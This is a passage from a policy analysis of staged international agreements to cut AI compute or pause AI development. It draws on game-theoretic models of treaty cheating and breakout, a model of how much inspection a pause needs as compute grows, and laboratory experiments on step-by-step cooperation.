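For the two states, the first cut is 20 points, followed by cuts of 13.3, 8.9 and so on. Each cut is two-thirds the size of the one before, which is the ratio of what a state loses by cutting a point to what its rival gains. A state that cheats at the first step avoids a loss of 40. It also forfeits a gain of 40, because the remaining cuts total 40 points and each point would bring it a net gain of 1. The two amounts are equal at every later step too.

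This is the fastest schedule that can hold. If the first cut were 25 points, a state that cheated would save 50 and forfeit only 35. Slower schedules leave some margin for error. If each cut were 80% of the previous one, the first would be 12 points, and a state that cheated would save 24 and forfeit 48. After six steps, however, each state would have cut 44 points instead of 55.

An endless series of shrinking cuts is hard to put into a treaty. By the ninth step the cut is less than one point, which inspectors might be unable to measure. But the states could stop after the eighth step, at 57.7 points, and rely on a continuing benefit to keep them following the schedule. That benefit would need to be worth only about 2.3, compared with 20 for equal steps. Drafters with little to offer at the end of an agreement therefore have a reason to put the largest cuts first.

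Admati and Perry's article describes another remedy, which they call a subscription game. Partners pledge contributions but pay only once the pledges cover the whole cost, and the outcome is efficient. The two states could similarly hand chips to a custodian, who disables them only when both have delivered their share and otherwise returns them. Neither would risk cutting alone, so they could make the whole cut at once. This requires a custodian that both trust and a way to check that neither has secretly kept other chips. Checking is probably harder, since a state could hand over every chip its rival knows about and keep the rest.

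### When cuts cannot be undone

Lockwood and Thomas mention disarmament as a case where cooperation may be very hard to reverse, because complex weapons are difficult to rebuild. Destroyed chips are similar, while chips in sealed storage are easy to bring back. In Lockwood and Thomas's model, a limited ability to reverse course allows more cooperation than full irreversibility does. A party that cheats can then do more damage, but its victim can also punish it more severely, and the second effect is larger. If the parties are patient enough, even a small degree of reversibility lets them move to full cooperation at once.

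This supports Plan A's idea of keeping reserves of compute in cold storage, but the two parties in the model are identical and can reverse at the same rate. If one state can unseal its chips in a week and the other needs six months, the slower state can punish the other less effectively and faces a larger threat.

In the six-step example, every point cut is an equal loss, but governments would probably give up their least useful chips first, so each further cut would hurt more. Lockwood and Thomas find that when losses rise smoothly in this way, cooperation stops short of the best level, however patient the parties are. Near that level, one more joint cut brings almost no net gain, while a party that skips its share still avoids the full loss from making it. In one of their numerical examples, full cooperation equals 1 and a gain in the next period is worth 80% of the same gain today. The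 parties begin at 0.4 and approach 0.8.

A compute limit might also bring most of its benefit only when it is complete. For example, a state might be safe from its rival's most dangerous systems only once the rival has made the full cut. Lockwood and Thomas show that gradual steps can then fail to deliver the benefit at all, because each party's final cut benefits only the other and so neither makes it. If the danger instead depends on the two states' combined compute, the state that makes the final cut shares in the benefit, as in Marx and Matthews's model. Gradual cuts therefore look more promising against a shared danger, such as losing control of AI, than against the fear of falling behind a rival.

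The states don't have to act at the same moment. Lockwood and Thomas consider a version of the model in which the parties take turns, each going further than the other's last position. One state would cut 20 points, the other would cut 33.3, and the first would then increase its cut to 42.2. If the states discount the future only a little, both do nearly as well as if they had moved together. One state still has to go first and risk 40, which may be the main obstacle if domestic critics see going first as weakness.

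### Starting small when each side doubts the other

The discussion so far has assumed that each state knows exactly what the other wants, but a government may suspect that its rival never intended to cooperate. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* studies two partners who doubt each other and jointly decide how much to put at stake over time. In the best equilibria, they generally start small and raise the stakes later. Partners who want to cooperate can do so however pessimistic they are at first, because they can make the initial stakes as small as necessary.

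Suppose a state thinks its rival is 90% likely to cheat at the first step and 10% likely to cooperate to the end. With a first cut of 10 points, the state would lose 20 if the rival cheated, an expected loss of 18. Its expected gain is only 6, a 10% chance of the full 60, so it would refuse. With a first cut of 3 points, the expected loss falls to 5.4, which is less than the expected gain, so the state has a reason to try.

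A patient cheat can defeat the test by complying at first and cheating later. If the second cut were 57 points, a cheat would accept a loss of 6 from complying with the first in order to gain 171 from its rival's second cut. The stakes must therefore rise slowly enough for a cheat to prefer taking its gain early. A research summary published by Grantome, a database of grants, gives this reason for starting small and applies it to arms reductions and troop withdrawals, which countries usually agree in phases. The first stages in the MIRI appendix require too small a sacrifice to expose a cheat in this way.

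In Watson's best equilibria, cheats reveal themselves quickly. He contrasts this with the outcome when the partners can renegotiate the schedule as they go. At a review point, two governments that have passed an early test may want to skip ahead to larger cuts, and a cheat that expects this has more reason to wait. It may therefore be wise to let a party leave at a review point but make it hard to speed up the schedule.

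Doubt is a reason to start with small cuts and increase them, but irreversibility creates the last-stage problem, which is a reason to start with large cuts and shrink them. An agreement that faces both problems might start with a few small cuts, require the largest once both sides have shown good faith, and require smaller ones after that. The right sizes would depend on how quickly the early stages reduced suspicion. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) links a similar choice to monitoring, for companies that give foreign suppliers a trial order before a large project. Governments that can observe each other well should learn more from each small cut, and so need fewer of them.

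### Open exit and cheating within a stage

A state that wants to stop cutting can say so at a review point, or it can stay in the agreement, let its rival make the next cut, and secretly skip its own. The table shows the results of each choice for a single ten-point step.

| What one state does | Its own result on the step | Its rival's result on the step |
|---|---|---|
| Complies | +10 | +10 |
| Leaves openly before the step | 0 | 0 |
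| Cheats during the step | +30 | −20 |

If a state leaves openly, its rival loses the gains it expected from later steps but does not make another cut without getting anything in return. Reserving the right to exit therefore exposes the parties much less than critics might fear. It also gives a reluctant state a way to stop that does far less harm than cheating.

Drafters can easily destroy this advantage by making the penalty for leaving the same as the penalty for cheating. A state that has decided to stop cooperating then does 30 better by cheating first. To make open exit the better choice, the expected penalty for cheating must exceed the penalty for leaving by more than 30. The less likely cheating is to be detected, the larger its penalty must be. Under Article XV of the MIRI agreement, a state that leaves lawfully must dismantle its large clusters, so the agreement would need very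 severe and reliable punishments for cheating.

The comparison changes if the leaver can rebuild faster than its rival. After three steps, each state has cut 30 points at a cost of 60. If one then leaves and quickly restores its compute while the other cannot, the slower state loses the benefit it received in return for its cuts and is left with a loss of 60. That is three times its loss from cheating within one step, and the potential loss grows by 20 with each completed step. If the slower state can rebuild after a delay, it loses part of this amount, depending on how long the delay lasts. Rules on exit should therefore focus on how fast each side can rebuild. A notice period helps if both sides can prepare during it, but may do harm if only the leaver can.

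### Escape clauses and the length of the agreement

Many agreements also let a party suspend an obligation without leaving. In 2001 the political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued that such escape clauses help governments that cannot predict domestic pressure. The penalty for using the clause must be high enough that governments don't use it constantly, but low enough that they don't break the agreement instead.

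In the example, suppose a power shortage raises one state's cost for a step from 20 to 50. Its cut is worth only 30 to the rival, so the two states together are better off if it skips the step. A fee of 30 would let it skip the step while fully compensating the rival, and cooperation could resume at the next step. In a normal step, the fee exceeds the 20 that a state would save by skipping, so the state complies. The fee works well with fixed dates, since a government can miss a date in an emergency without destroying the agreement. But at the last step a state might skip the cut and refuse to pay, so the parties would again need a deposit or some other outside security.

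In a 1998 model, the political scientist James Fearon separated bargaining over an agreement from enforcing it. When governments expect an agreement to last a long time, enforcement is easier because a cheat has more to lose. But governments also hold out longer for better terms, because they will have to live with the result for longer. The six-step example leaves out this drawback of binding timetables. Stages let governments bargain over less at a time, although they may still bargain hard over the first stage if they expect it to set the pattern for the rest.

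Short agreements have a different drawback, which the economist Bård Harstad identified in models of climate treaties. A country that invests in clean technology can cut emissions more cheaply, so the others will ask it for deeper cuts at the next negotiation. Countries expect this and invest less, and a short agreement can leave them worse off than having no agreement. A state that learned to do safe and useful work with fewer chips might face demands for a larger cut at the next review. Drafters could protect such investments by fixing each party's share of the later cuts in advance while preserving the right to exit.

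Shifts in power create a problem that a longer agreement may not solve. In 2006 the political scientist Robert Powell argued that a declining state may choose to fight now because its rival cannot credibly promise to be generous once it is stronger. This happens when the shift is so large and rapid that nothing the rival can offer in the meantime makes up for the loss. A large cut in compute could cause such a shift if it hurt one state's AI programme much more than the other's. Making the cut in smaller stages would spread out the change and let the parties adjust the terms. It would not help if the shift came from outside the agreement, for example from a new algorithm that only one country had.

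### Where the assumptions fail for AI

The six-step example assumes that each state detects cheating before the next step. If detection took one step longer, a state that cheated from the start would save 40 and forfeit 40, so it would have no clear reason to comply even at the first step. With cuts that shrink at each step, the largest first cut the agreement could sustain would fall from 20 points to 11. An agreement with slower inspections therefore has to proceed more slowly.

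A risk that the agreement will collapse for unrelated reasons has a similar effect, because it makes future gains less certain. One of Plan A's authors gave a 50% chance of breakdown or serious decline within ten years, which is about 7% a year if spread evenly. At that rate, the largest first cut would fall from 20 points to 17 with annual stages. With five-year stages, the risk per stage would be about 29%, and the first cut could be no larger than 3.4 points. If the risk between stages reached one-third, no schedule of shrinking cuts would work without some other support. This is a strong argument for short stages, provided inspectors can keep up.

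Cheating might not end cooperation. *Credible Commitments* describes salami tactics, in which a state takes steps too small to trigger the threatened response. For example, a state could cut nine points instead of ten each time. After the first step its rival would have lost 3, but by ending the agreement it would lose another 35 in later gains, 7 for each remaining step, so it might well tolerate this. A proportionate response works better than ending the agreement. If the rival cuts one point less at the next step, it saves 2 and the cheating state loses 3, which is more than that state gained by cheating. Like other punishments inside the agreement, this fails at the last step.

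The most doubtful assumption is that each hidden point is worth the same. Suppose both states start with 100 points of compute. A state that skips the first ten-point cut has 100 points to its rival's 90, a lead of 11%. If it instead complies for five steps and cheats on the sixth, it has 50 to its rival's 40, a lead of 25%. If a modest lead can decide the race, late cheating could be far more tempting than it appears from the table of savings, and the loser might no longer be able to punish the cheater. A continuing benefit worth 20 would then be much too small. The values of 2 and 3 would also change during the agreement as chips and algorithms improved, which would shorten the response window even if both states kept every promise.

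## What a model of growing compute implies for the length of a pause

Gan works out how fast the response window shrinks when two countries pause AI development but keep building data centres. In the main example, both countries stop making their systems more capable for 36 months but continue their safety research, while their installed compute doubles every six months. The gap between their best systems stays the same, but each month the country that is behind could close it faster, because its compute keeps growing.

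### Why a later breakout succeeds sooner

The follower starts six months behind the leader. It advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which means picking up methods the leader has already discovered. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower approaches a leader that has stopped. Suppose the gap is G, diffusion closes a share δ of it each month, and the follower's own research advances at a steady speed a. The follower then catches up after

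ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

At first, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress. As the gap narrows, the follower has to make more of its progress on its own, so at the start of the pause it needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

The follower's own research also speeds up over time. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so the follower's research capacity doubles every year. If the follower breaks out at month 12, it reaches the leader's level in 8.61 months. If it breaks out at month 24, it takes 5.74 months. The time does not halve each year, partly because extra compute does not speed up diffusion.

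The starting values come from a paper by the AI Futures Project. *How to pace the US frontier* puts the US lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Both figures are judgements, and nobody has measured the share of diffusion they imply. In the simpler version of the model, with steady research, a four-month lead implies a share of 94% and an eight-month lead implies 58%.

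A year is far less than the decade or more that *Introducing Plan A* estimates for a secret project with 1.5% of the chips. That project has to gain a decisive advantage with very little compute, whereas Gan's follower uses its whole research programme and only has to overtake a rival that has stopped advancing. If inspectors could confine a breakout to hidden chips, the window would be much longer than the model implies.

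### How much monitoring an agreement needs and can afford

The model assigns each country a value for each of four outcomes. Survival is worth 1. Strategic control is worth 4, and the countries split that value equally if both pause or both race. Development subtracts 0.8 from a country's value, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| What happens | Chance of catastrophe | Value to the country |
|---|---|---|
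| Both countries pause | 10% | C = 2.5 |
| The country breaks out and its rival does not respond | 20% | B = 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 40% | R = 1.0 |
| The country waits while its rival advances | 20% | 0.6 |

Mutual restraint, for example, is worth 90% of 3 (survival plus half of the control), minus 0.2.

The two countries pay for inspections that would discover a secret advance at an average rate of m findings per month. The chance of a discovery within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheat that is discovered in time ends up in a race, worth 1.0, and one that escapes discovery gets 3.2. Cheating doesn't pay if this gamble is worth no more than the 2.5 from complying, which requires

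m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(B − R) / (C − R)].

The monitoring rate needed is the temptation to break out divided by the response window. The temptation is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, so a 12-month window requires 0.383/12 = 0.032 findings a month.

The second bound comes from what the countries are willing to pay. Each gains C − R, or 1.5, by cooperating instead of racing, and will not spend more than that on inspections. If a unit of monitoring costs each country η, then

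m ≤ (C − R) / η.

With η set at 27, the highest acceptable rate is 1.5/27 = 0.056 findings a month. The two bounds meet at a window of 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is any shorter, deterring a breakout takes more monitoring than the agreement is worth.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Cost to each country, against a gain of 1.5 |
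|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 |

The catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, the date of the last review at which both countries would still have reason to continue, assuming the leader can restart its programme at once. At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither country would pay them enough to do it.

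"Deter" here means only that complying is as good a choice as cheating, because a cheat has so much to lose if caught. At 0.032 findings a month, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout. They would have only a 32% chance of discovering it within the year, so a cheat would succeed about two times in three. Few governments would sign a pause on those terms. To reduce a cheat's chance of success to 10%, inspectors would need 0.19 findings a month from the start, more than three times the rate either country would accept. Month 18.9 is therefore too optimistic for a government that wants real protection.

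Nor does affordable monitoring guarantee that the countries cooperate. If each expects the other to race, racing is still the best reply.

### What moves the date

| Change from the main example | Last workable review |
|---|---|
| No change | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | None |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
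| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | Month 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and gains nothing from diffusion | None |
| The countries are equal and a 12-month lead is decisive | Month 12.4 |

If monitoring costs half as much, a window of only 3.45 months is enough for the countries. The calculation stops at month 31.8 because a breakout started then could not succeed before the pause ended. If monitoring costs twice as much, an agreement is impossible from the first day.

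Matched safety research lengthens the pause by making cooperation more valuable. In the main example, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. In the simulation, requiring it to keep up would cut the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by about a third. Gan applies the same cut to the 10% in the table of values, which raises the value of a mutual pause from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating slightly less tempting and monitoring slightly more valuable, which together add more than six months to the pause. The extra time would disappear if checking the safety research raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

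An agreement is hardest for near-equal rivals. A follower with the leader's compute that relied entirely on its own research would catch up in 4.4 months, so the countries would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the cost were half the usual amount, they could start an agreement, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months. If the two are already level, a cheat moves ahead immediately. Whether an agreement works then depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive, and none works if six months is enough.

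Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that Plan A would let China nearly catch up with the United States in compute as well as in algorithms. In Gan's model, the concessions that make the plan attractive to China also reduce the time each side has to respond to cheating.

The values in the table also assume that governments put the chance of catastrophe in a race at 40%. The AI Futures Project gives a much grimmer example, in which a full-speed transition from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top experts takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an AI takeover. In Gan's simulation of two countries racing on those assumptions, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. At that risk, a leader that discovered cheating at the start of the pause would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it from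 cheating.

Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, so the threat to restart it becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the usual cost of monitoring, the agreement works from then until month 10.4. Before the threat is credible, both countries might need another reason to comply, such as a deposit they would lose by cheating. If a full-speed transition carries a 25% risk instead, the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding the race is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately.

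The loss from ending a pause early depends on how quickly the pause's benefits accumulate. In the simulation, a 12-month mutual pause reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, a 24-month pause reduces it to 7%, and a 36-month pause to 2.3%. Most of the benefit comes in the first two years, which is roughly how long the agreement can last in the main example. But these figures assume that whichever country finishes first can end the danger from the other's AI. If both programmes run to completion, a 24-month pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

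### What the model leaves out

The window shrinks because compute grows, but the figure of month 18.9 also depends on the invented national values and the invented cost of monitoring. The model also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it, which may not be true. In the simulation, even a leader that waits out all 36 months while the follower secretly advances still reaches the final level of capability first, at month 39.6. The follower's breakout is therefore dangerous only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance because the follower can act on it before the leader recovers.

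Inspectors in the model make no false accusations, and both governments see every finding. Inspections cost money but reveal no secrets that could weaken the country being inspected. Relaxing either assumption would probably make an agreement harder to sustain.

Finally, Gan analyses one review block at a time, meaning the decisions made at a single review date. A country that breaks out cannot change its mind, and the countries do not renegotiate or look ahead to later renewals. Repeated renewal might help, because each country would have more future cooperation to lose by breaking out. The model therefore does not compare an agreement with repeated exits to one with binding dates. The design conclusions below are inferences from its numbers.

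### How long a stage can safely be

The response window shrinks as a pause goes on, so a detection standard that works at the start can fail later. If the follower cheats at month 12 of a 24-month pause and inspectors discover it ten months later, they have met a one-year standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before the discovery.

Stages can limit how long a paused leader is exposed. If each stage is shorter than the catch-up time and countries are free to restart at the end of it, a breakout that begins during a stage cannot succeed before the stage ends. With Gan's catch-up times, the first two stages could last up to 12 and 8.6 months, and the next three up to about 6.5, 5 and 4 months, so five stages would just cover a 36-month pause. If restarting takes time, each stage has to be shorter.

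This protects the leader only if it learns of the cheating or restarts anyway. Suppose the stages last six months and the follower breaks out just after the review at month 12. At the month 18 review, the follower still needs 2.6 months to catch up, so the leader keeps its lead if it restarts then. If the leader has noticed nothing and renews as usual, it will fall behind before month 21, and the next review isn't until month 24.

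Routine renewal would be reasonable for a government with no evidence of cheating. If leaving starts a race whatever the rival has been doing, the values in the table make leaving worth 1.0, while staying is worth 2.5 if the rival is honest and 0.6 if it is not. A government would prefer to leave only if it thought cheating was more than about 79% likely, so a review without new evidence would seldom stop a breakout. Inspectors should therefore complete a thorough check shortly before each review. If the check is reliable, cheating can go unnoticed for at most one stage.

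An agreement with fixed deadlines could schedule the same checks, but a reserved exit lets a government act on a suspicion it cannot prove. Under a binding timetable, a government that restarted without proof would be in breach.

A penalty for leaving the agreement could undermine deterrence even when cheating is proven. After a confirmed breakout, restarting is worth only 0.4 more to the victim than continuing to wait. If the penalty exceeded 0.4, the victim would stay paused and the follower could cheat safely. A binding timetable therefore needs to release a country from its obligations as soon as inspectors confirm that its rival has cheated.

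Notice periods raise the same problem. If the victim had to give the four months' notice that Finke proposes, the last workable review would move from month 18.9 to about month 4. With the 12 months' notice in the MIRI draft, no review would be workable. A country responding to a breakout can't wait that long, though these periods may suit an ordinary departure.

### What a fixed five-year pause would require

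In the model, a pause cannot last nearly as long as five years if the cost of monitoring stays constant. Extending Gan's equation gives a catch-up time of about 3.5 months after three years, two months after four, and little more than one month near the end of the fifth. For monitoring to remain affordable, its cost would have to fall to half its original level around the end of the third year and to about a sixth by the end of the fifth. The leader would also have to be able to restart within weeks.

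Governments that sign a fixed five-year term commit before they know whether inspectors can improve this quickly. They could write the improvements into the timetable, for example by requiring inspectors to detect a test violation within six months by the second year and within two months by the fourth. But a missed inspection target would need a consequence, such as permission to leave. In a staged agreement, the parties could make each renewal depend on passing the test. If the pause became unsafe, they would then find out earlier, but they would still have to be willing to end it.

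If compute grew more slowly, the last workable review could come later. According to figures that Forethought quotes, Plan A assumes that the stock of compute grows by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034 to 2040, compared with Gan's factor of four. A rough rescaling to the middle of that range moves the last workable review from 19 months to about four years. This estimate still assumes a 12-month catch-up time when the pause begins, which may be too long once China has gained compute and access to public research.

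Extra compute might also speed up AI research more than Gan assumes. In Gan's equations, ten times the compute makes research about three times as fast. Forethought uses Plan A's estimate that it makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times as fast. On that estimate, a hundredfold growth in compute shortens a year-long explosion to about two weeks. For two equal countries with the same growth in compute, Gan's formula shortens an 18-month transition to about three months. Three months leaves time for an inspection and a meeting, but in two weeks a country could break out and finish between two monthly reviews. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so we can't tell from the available evidence which estimate is right.

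Forethought also doubts that governments would respond quickly enough, or at all. In Plan A, they would have to destroy factories and robots as well as data centres, and the cheat might already have copied its best systems elsewhere. Restarting a research programme is a much milder response, so this objection applies less to Gan's model. But in both cases deterrence depends on a government choosing to act after it has grown used to the benefits of the deal.

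The parties could also limit the growth of compute. In the model, the catch-up time stops falling once the follower's research capacity stops growing. Compute has grown about ninefold by month 18.9, so a verified cap below that level would keep the window above the critical length as long as the other values stayed the same.

Forethought leans towards freezing the construction of chips and factories at first, and making slow progress through better software. One argument for this order is that governments can add compute later but would be very reluctant to destroy valuable data centres. A staged agreement should then begin with the freeze and consider relaxing it at later reviews. But the parties would give up the advantages that Plan A seeks from extra compute, namely safer methods and fewer leaks to secret projects.

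### Setting the limit by breakout time

Drafters could also define the limit by how much time it leaves governments to respond. A September 2026 proposal would base what each country may keep on breakout time, meaning the time a skilled, well-funded team would need to build gravely dangerous AI, starting with the permitted systems and chips. The Iran nuclear deal similarly aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, the proposed breakout time is two to three years, so that governments would still have about a year if the estimate were badly wrong.

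Under this rule, the parties could allow a more capable model if they also allowed fewer chips. If a leaked technique made training more efficient, they would have to permit fewer chips or delete their most capable model to restore the original margin. A fixed cap on chips would let the margin shrink. The rule would counter the growth in compute that drives Gan's result, although Gan measures the time a follower needs to overtake a paused rival, while the proposal measures the time needed to reach a dangerous level.

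The parties would find it hard to agree on an estimate of the breakout time. AI systems help to build their successors, so progress may accelerate in ways nobody can predict well. Uranium enrichment is easier to estimate because inspectors can weigh the material, and each kilogram takes about as much work as the last. A country that stood to lose its best model would also have a strong reason to argue that the breakout time was still long enough. The parties could revise the estimate at each review in a staged agreement, or on set dates in a fixed-deadline one. In both cases, they would need to decide beforehand who makes the estimate and what limits apply during a dispute.

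## What laboratory experiments on step-by-step cooperation found

The theories and the model above assume that governments calculate their advantage exactly. Economists and psychologists have tested how people behave in similar situations by paying volunteers, mostly students, according to the choices they and their partners make. A staged agreement combines small first steps, a chance to see what the other side did before going on, and a right to leave. To isolate the effect of one feature, an experimenter has to change it and keep the other two the same.

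### Starting small

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) report the clearest test of small first steps in *One Step at a Time*. They put 256 people into 64 groups of four at Renmin University in Beijing. In each period, every member received 20 points and chose whether to give a fixed number of them, the stake, to a joint project. If all four gave, each got back twice the stake. If anyone did not give, those who had given lost their stake.

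From period 7 to period 12, every group faced the same high stake, usually 14 points. The three main treatments differed only in the first six periods.

| Stake in periods 1 to 6 | Groups | All four gave in period 7 | All four gave in period 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High from the start | 18 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 2 points, then a jump to the high stake | 18 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Rising by 2 points a period, from 2 to 12 | 18 | 66.7% | 61.1% |

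The remaining ten groups faced the high stake from the start but received a larger fee for showing up, to test whether richer players simply give more. Only 30% of these groups succeeded in period 7, so wealth does not explain the result. There is strong statistical evidence that rising stakes work better than a high initial stake, but the evidence that they work better than a sudden jump is weaker (p = 0.06).

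About 70% of the groups that had played for 2 points were succeeding in period 6. When the stake jumped to 14 points, the share of people who gave fell by only 15 percentage points, but the success rate fell by 40 percentage points because a single refusal made a project fail. The sequence in the MIRI appendix has a similar jump at its fourth stage. If the result carries over to states, the drafters should put some intermediate limits before that jump.

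However, the effect would probably be smaller with only two governments. In the first period, about 60% of people gave at the high stake and over 90% at the low one. If people decide independently, all four members of a group would give 13% of the time at the high stake and 66% at the low one. In pairs, both would give 36% and 81% of the time, so a low stake would roughly double the success rate instead of multiplying it by five.

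The game also leaves out the temptation to cheat. A player who expects the other three to give earns more by giving too, and should give if the chance that all three will is at least 50%. Small steps therefore helped people who wanted to cooperate but doubted their partners, which is a different problem from that of a government that would gain by breaking out. The players also did not know the later stakes or the number of periods, so they could not reason backwards from a last stage, as governments could with a published schedule.

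A 2006 experiment by James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson more closely resembles a breakout. Two players played a prisoner's dilemma twice. In this game, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2007) report in *Giving Little by Little* that splitting the stakes between two plays raised both cooperation and earnings, and that the best split put the smaller stake first. But Ye and colleagues point out that cooperation was low in the high-stakes play, where a compute agreement would need it most.

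Ye and colleagues review a 2006 experiment in which Weber found that groups coordinate better if they start small and add members slowly. This favours starting with two states and admitting others later. They also review a 2013 experiment in which Offerman and van der Veen tried to revive cooperation that had already failed, and found that a large subsidy for contributing worked better when it came all at once. A reward for joining an agreement in the middle of a race might likewise work better if it is large from the start.

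Trust built in small steps did not last long once people changed partners. After period 12, Ye and colleagues shuffled everyone into new groups. At first, 86% of the people who had experienced rising stakes gave, compared with 74% of the others, but this difference disappeared after one period. Similarly, a new government may not inherit the confidence that its predecessor earned.

The team ran a follow-up with 24 people, too few to repeat the main comparison, but their answers suggested that early success had raised their confidence in their partners. The team entered the experiment in a public registry (Asher, Nikolov and Ye, 2015) five years after the original sessions, so the entry does not show that they had settled their hypotheses in advance.

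### Seeing what the other side did

Duffy and colleagues separated the effect of observation from that of the number of steps. They put 300 people into groups of three and gave each person six chips. A player earned 10 cents for each chip kept. Each chip given away paid every group member 5 cents, up to a group total of 12 chips. Giving a chip therefore cost the giver a net 5 cents but earned the group 15 cents. In some sessions, each member also received a 10-cent bonus if the group reached 12 chips. Everyone played 15 games, and partners changed from game to game.

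| Rounds in which players could give | Bonus for reaching 12 chips | Information between rounds | Average chips given per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | | 3.02 |
| Four | Yes | Yes | 6.51 |
| One | No | | 2.65 |
| Four | No | Yes | 5.16 |
| Four | No | No | 4.15 |

Spreading contributions over four rounds about doubled what people gave, with or without the bonus. Sixty percent of the increase remained even when players learned nothing about each other until the end of the game. The rest, about one chip per group, may be due to chance. With only four sessions per treatment, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of players observing each other.

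Individual choices suggest that players responded to what they saw their partners do. When players could see that their partners had given something in the previous round, they gave 34% of the time, compared with 9% when they could see that their partners had given nothing. When players could not see their partners' choices, the rates were 21% and 17%. Seeing those choices could therefore discourage giving as well as encourage it.

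Duffy and colleagues suggest that four rounds may raise total contributions partly because people have four chances to give by mistake. Governments do not dismantle data centres by mistake, so the doubling is weak evidence for staged cuts in compute.

The same experiment gives evidence on whether people reason backwards from the last step. Without a bonus, a selfish player who did so would give nothing in any round. Most groups gave something, contrary to that prediction, but the average group total over four rounds fell from 7.24 chips in the first five games to 3.25 in the last five. Practice moved people towards the prediction, and governments have advisers who can work through the reasoning before they start. The bonus, which gives players a reason to take the last step, raised the number of four-round games that reached 12 chips from 18 to 38 out of 300, which is still only 13%.

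Observation may be more useful when people can talk. In *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-goods Experiment*, Oprea, Charness and Friedman (2012) let groups of four adjust their contributions continuously. Continuous adjustment alone helped little because the players struggled to coordinate. When they could also communicate freely, the median player contributed everything. Most of the experiments described here forbid communication, so they may understate what two governments with working diplomatic channels could achieve.

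### Taking a contribution back

A party can leave an agreement by refusing the next step or by reversing steps already taken. Several experimenters have varied whether players can reverse earlier steps. In *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*, Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001) used groups of five. Each player received 50 tokens per round and had 90 seconds to move some of them into a group account, which paid every member a third of a token for each token in it. Only the tokens in the account when time ran out counted.

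In the first experiment, with 50 people, everyone could watch all the contributions change. Half the groups could only raise their contributions, while the other half could also lower them. Average contributions over the ten rounds did not differ significantly between the two halves, but contributions declined in the groups that could withdraw and stayed fairly stable in the others. Some players who could withdraw left large sums in the account until the last few seconds and then took them out.

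The second experiment, with 100 people, showed players only the highest or the lowest contribution in their group. Contributions rose over time in one of the four conditions, where players saw the lowest contribution and nobody could withdraw. These players could add one token at a time and wait for the slowest member to catch up. Three of the five groups in this condition contributed between 60% and 100% of their tokens in the later rounds. The other two ended below 10%, one of them after a member had contributed nothing in seven of the ten rounds.

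With five groups per condition, a single stubborn player can change the result. Attempts to repeat or extend the work have partly succeeded. Ishii and Kurzban, in *Real Time Public Goods in Japan*, ran similar games with Japanese participants, who behaved much like the Americans, with one notable difference. Kurzban and Rigdon (2008), in *Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust*, had one player invest in another and compared rising steps with a single investment, falling steps and unrestricted amounts. They described the results as mixed.

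Other evidence suggests that people take back contributions when they can. In *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem*, players built up a shared stock over many rounds and at first invested more than theory predicted. When investments were reversible, they later withdrew the excess.

*Revocable commitments to public goods provision under the real‐time protocol of play* (Goren and colleagues, 2004) seems to contradict this, but it shows only that withdrawable contributions can work when people can watch and react, not that the right to withdraw helped. Players could withdraw at any time during a round, yet they contributed considerably more than people usually do when they all choose at once. The comparison was with simultaneous choice, not with irrevocable contributions. The project was also all or nothing, so a player who withdrew could lose the whole benefit.

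These results apply most directly to exit without notice. A player who withdraws two seconds before the end leaves the others no time to respond. Chips in sealed storage would be safer than the experiments suggest if inspectors detected broken seals in time for the other side to respond in kind, as in Lockwood and Thomas's model.

### Obligations that may only rise

Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, each new national pledge is supposed to go further than the last. Gallier and Sturm tested this kind of ratchet in *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas* (2020). Participants had to contribute either at least as much as in the previous period or strictly more. They gave less at the beginning because a generous start would have committed them to more later.

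Later work by overlapping teams found the same weakness. In *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect in the voluntary provision of public goods*, Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2022) also tested a minimum contribution for everyone, based on the lowest common denominator. A binding minimum improved cooperation, but a non-binding one did not, because even people who had begun cooperatively cut their contributions when others fell short of the minimum.

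Earlier results on pledges support the same conclusion. According to Kurzban and colleagues, Chen and Komorita found in 1994 that people pledged and gave up to 73% of their money when a pledge bound the whole group to the same amount, compared with 36% when it bound only the person who made it. Binding commitments can therefore increase cooperation if they bind everyone, which is the strongest support in these experiments for a binding timetable.

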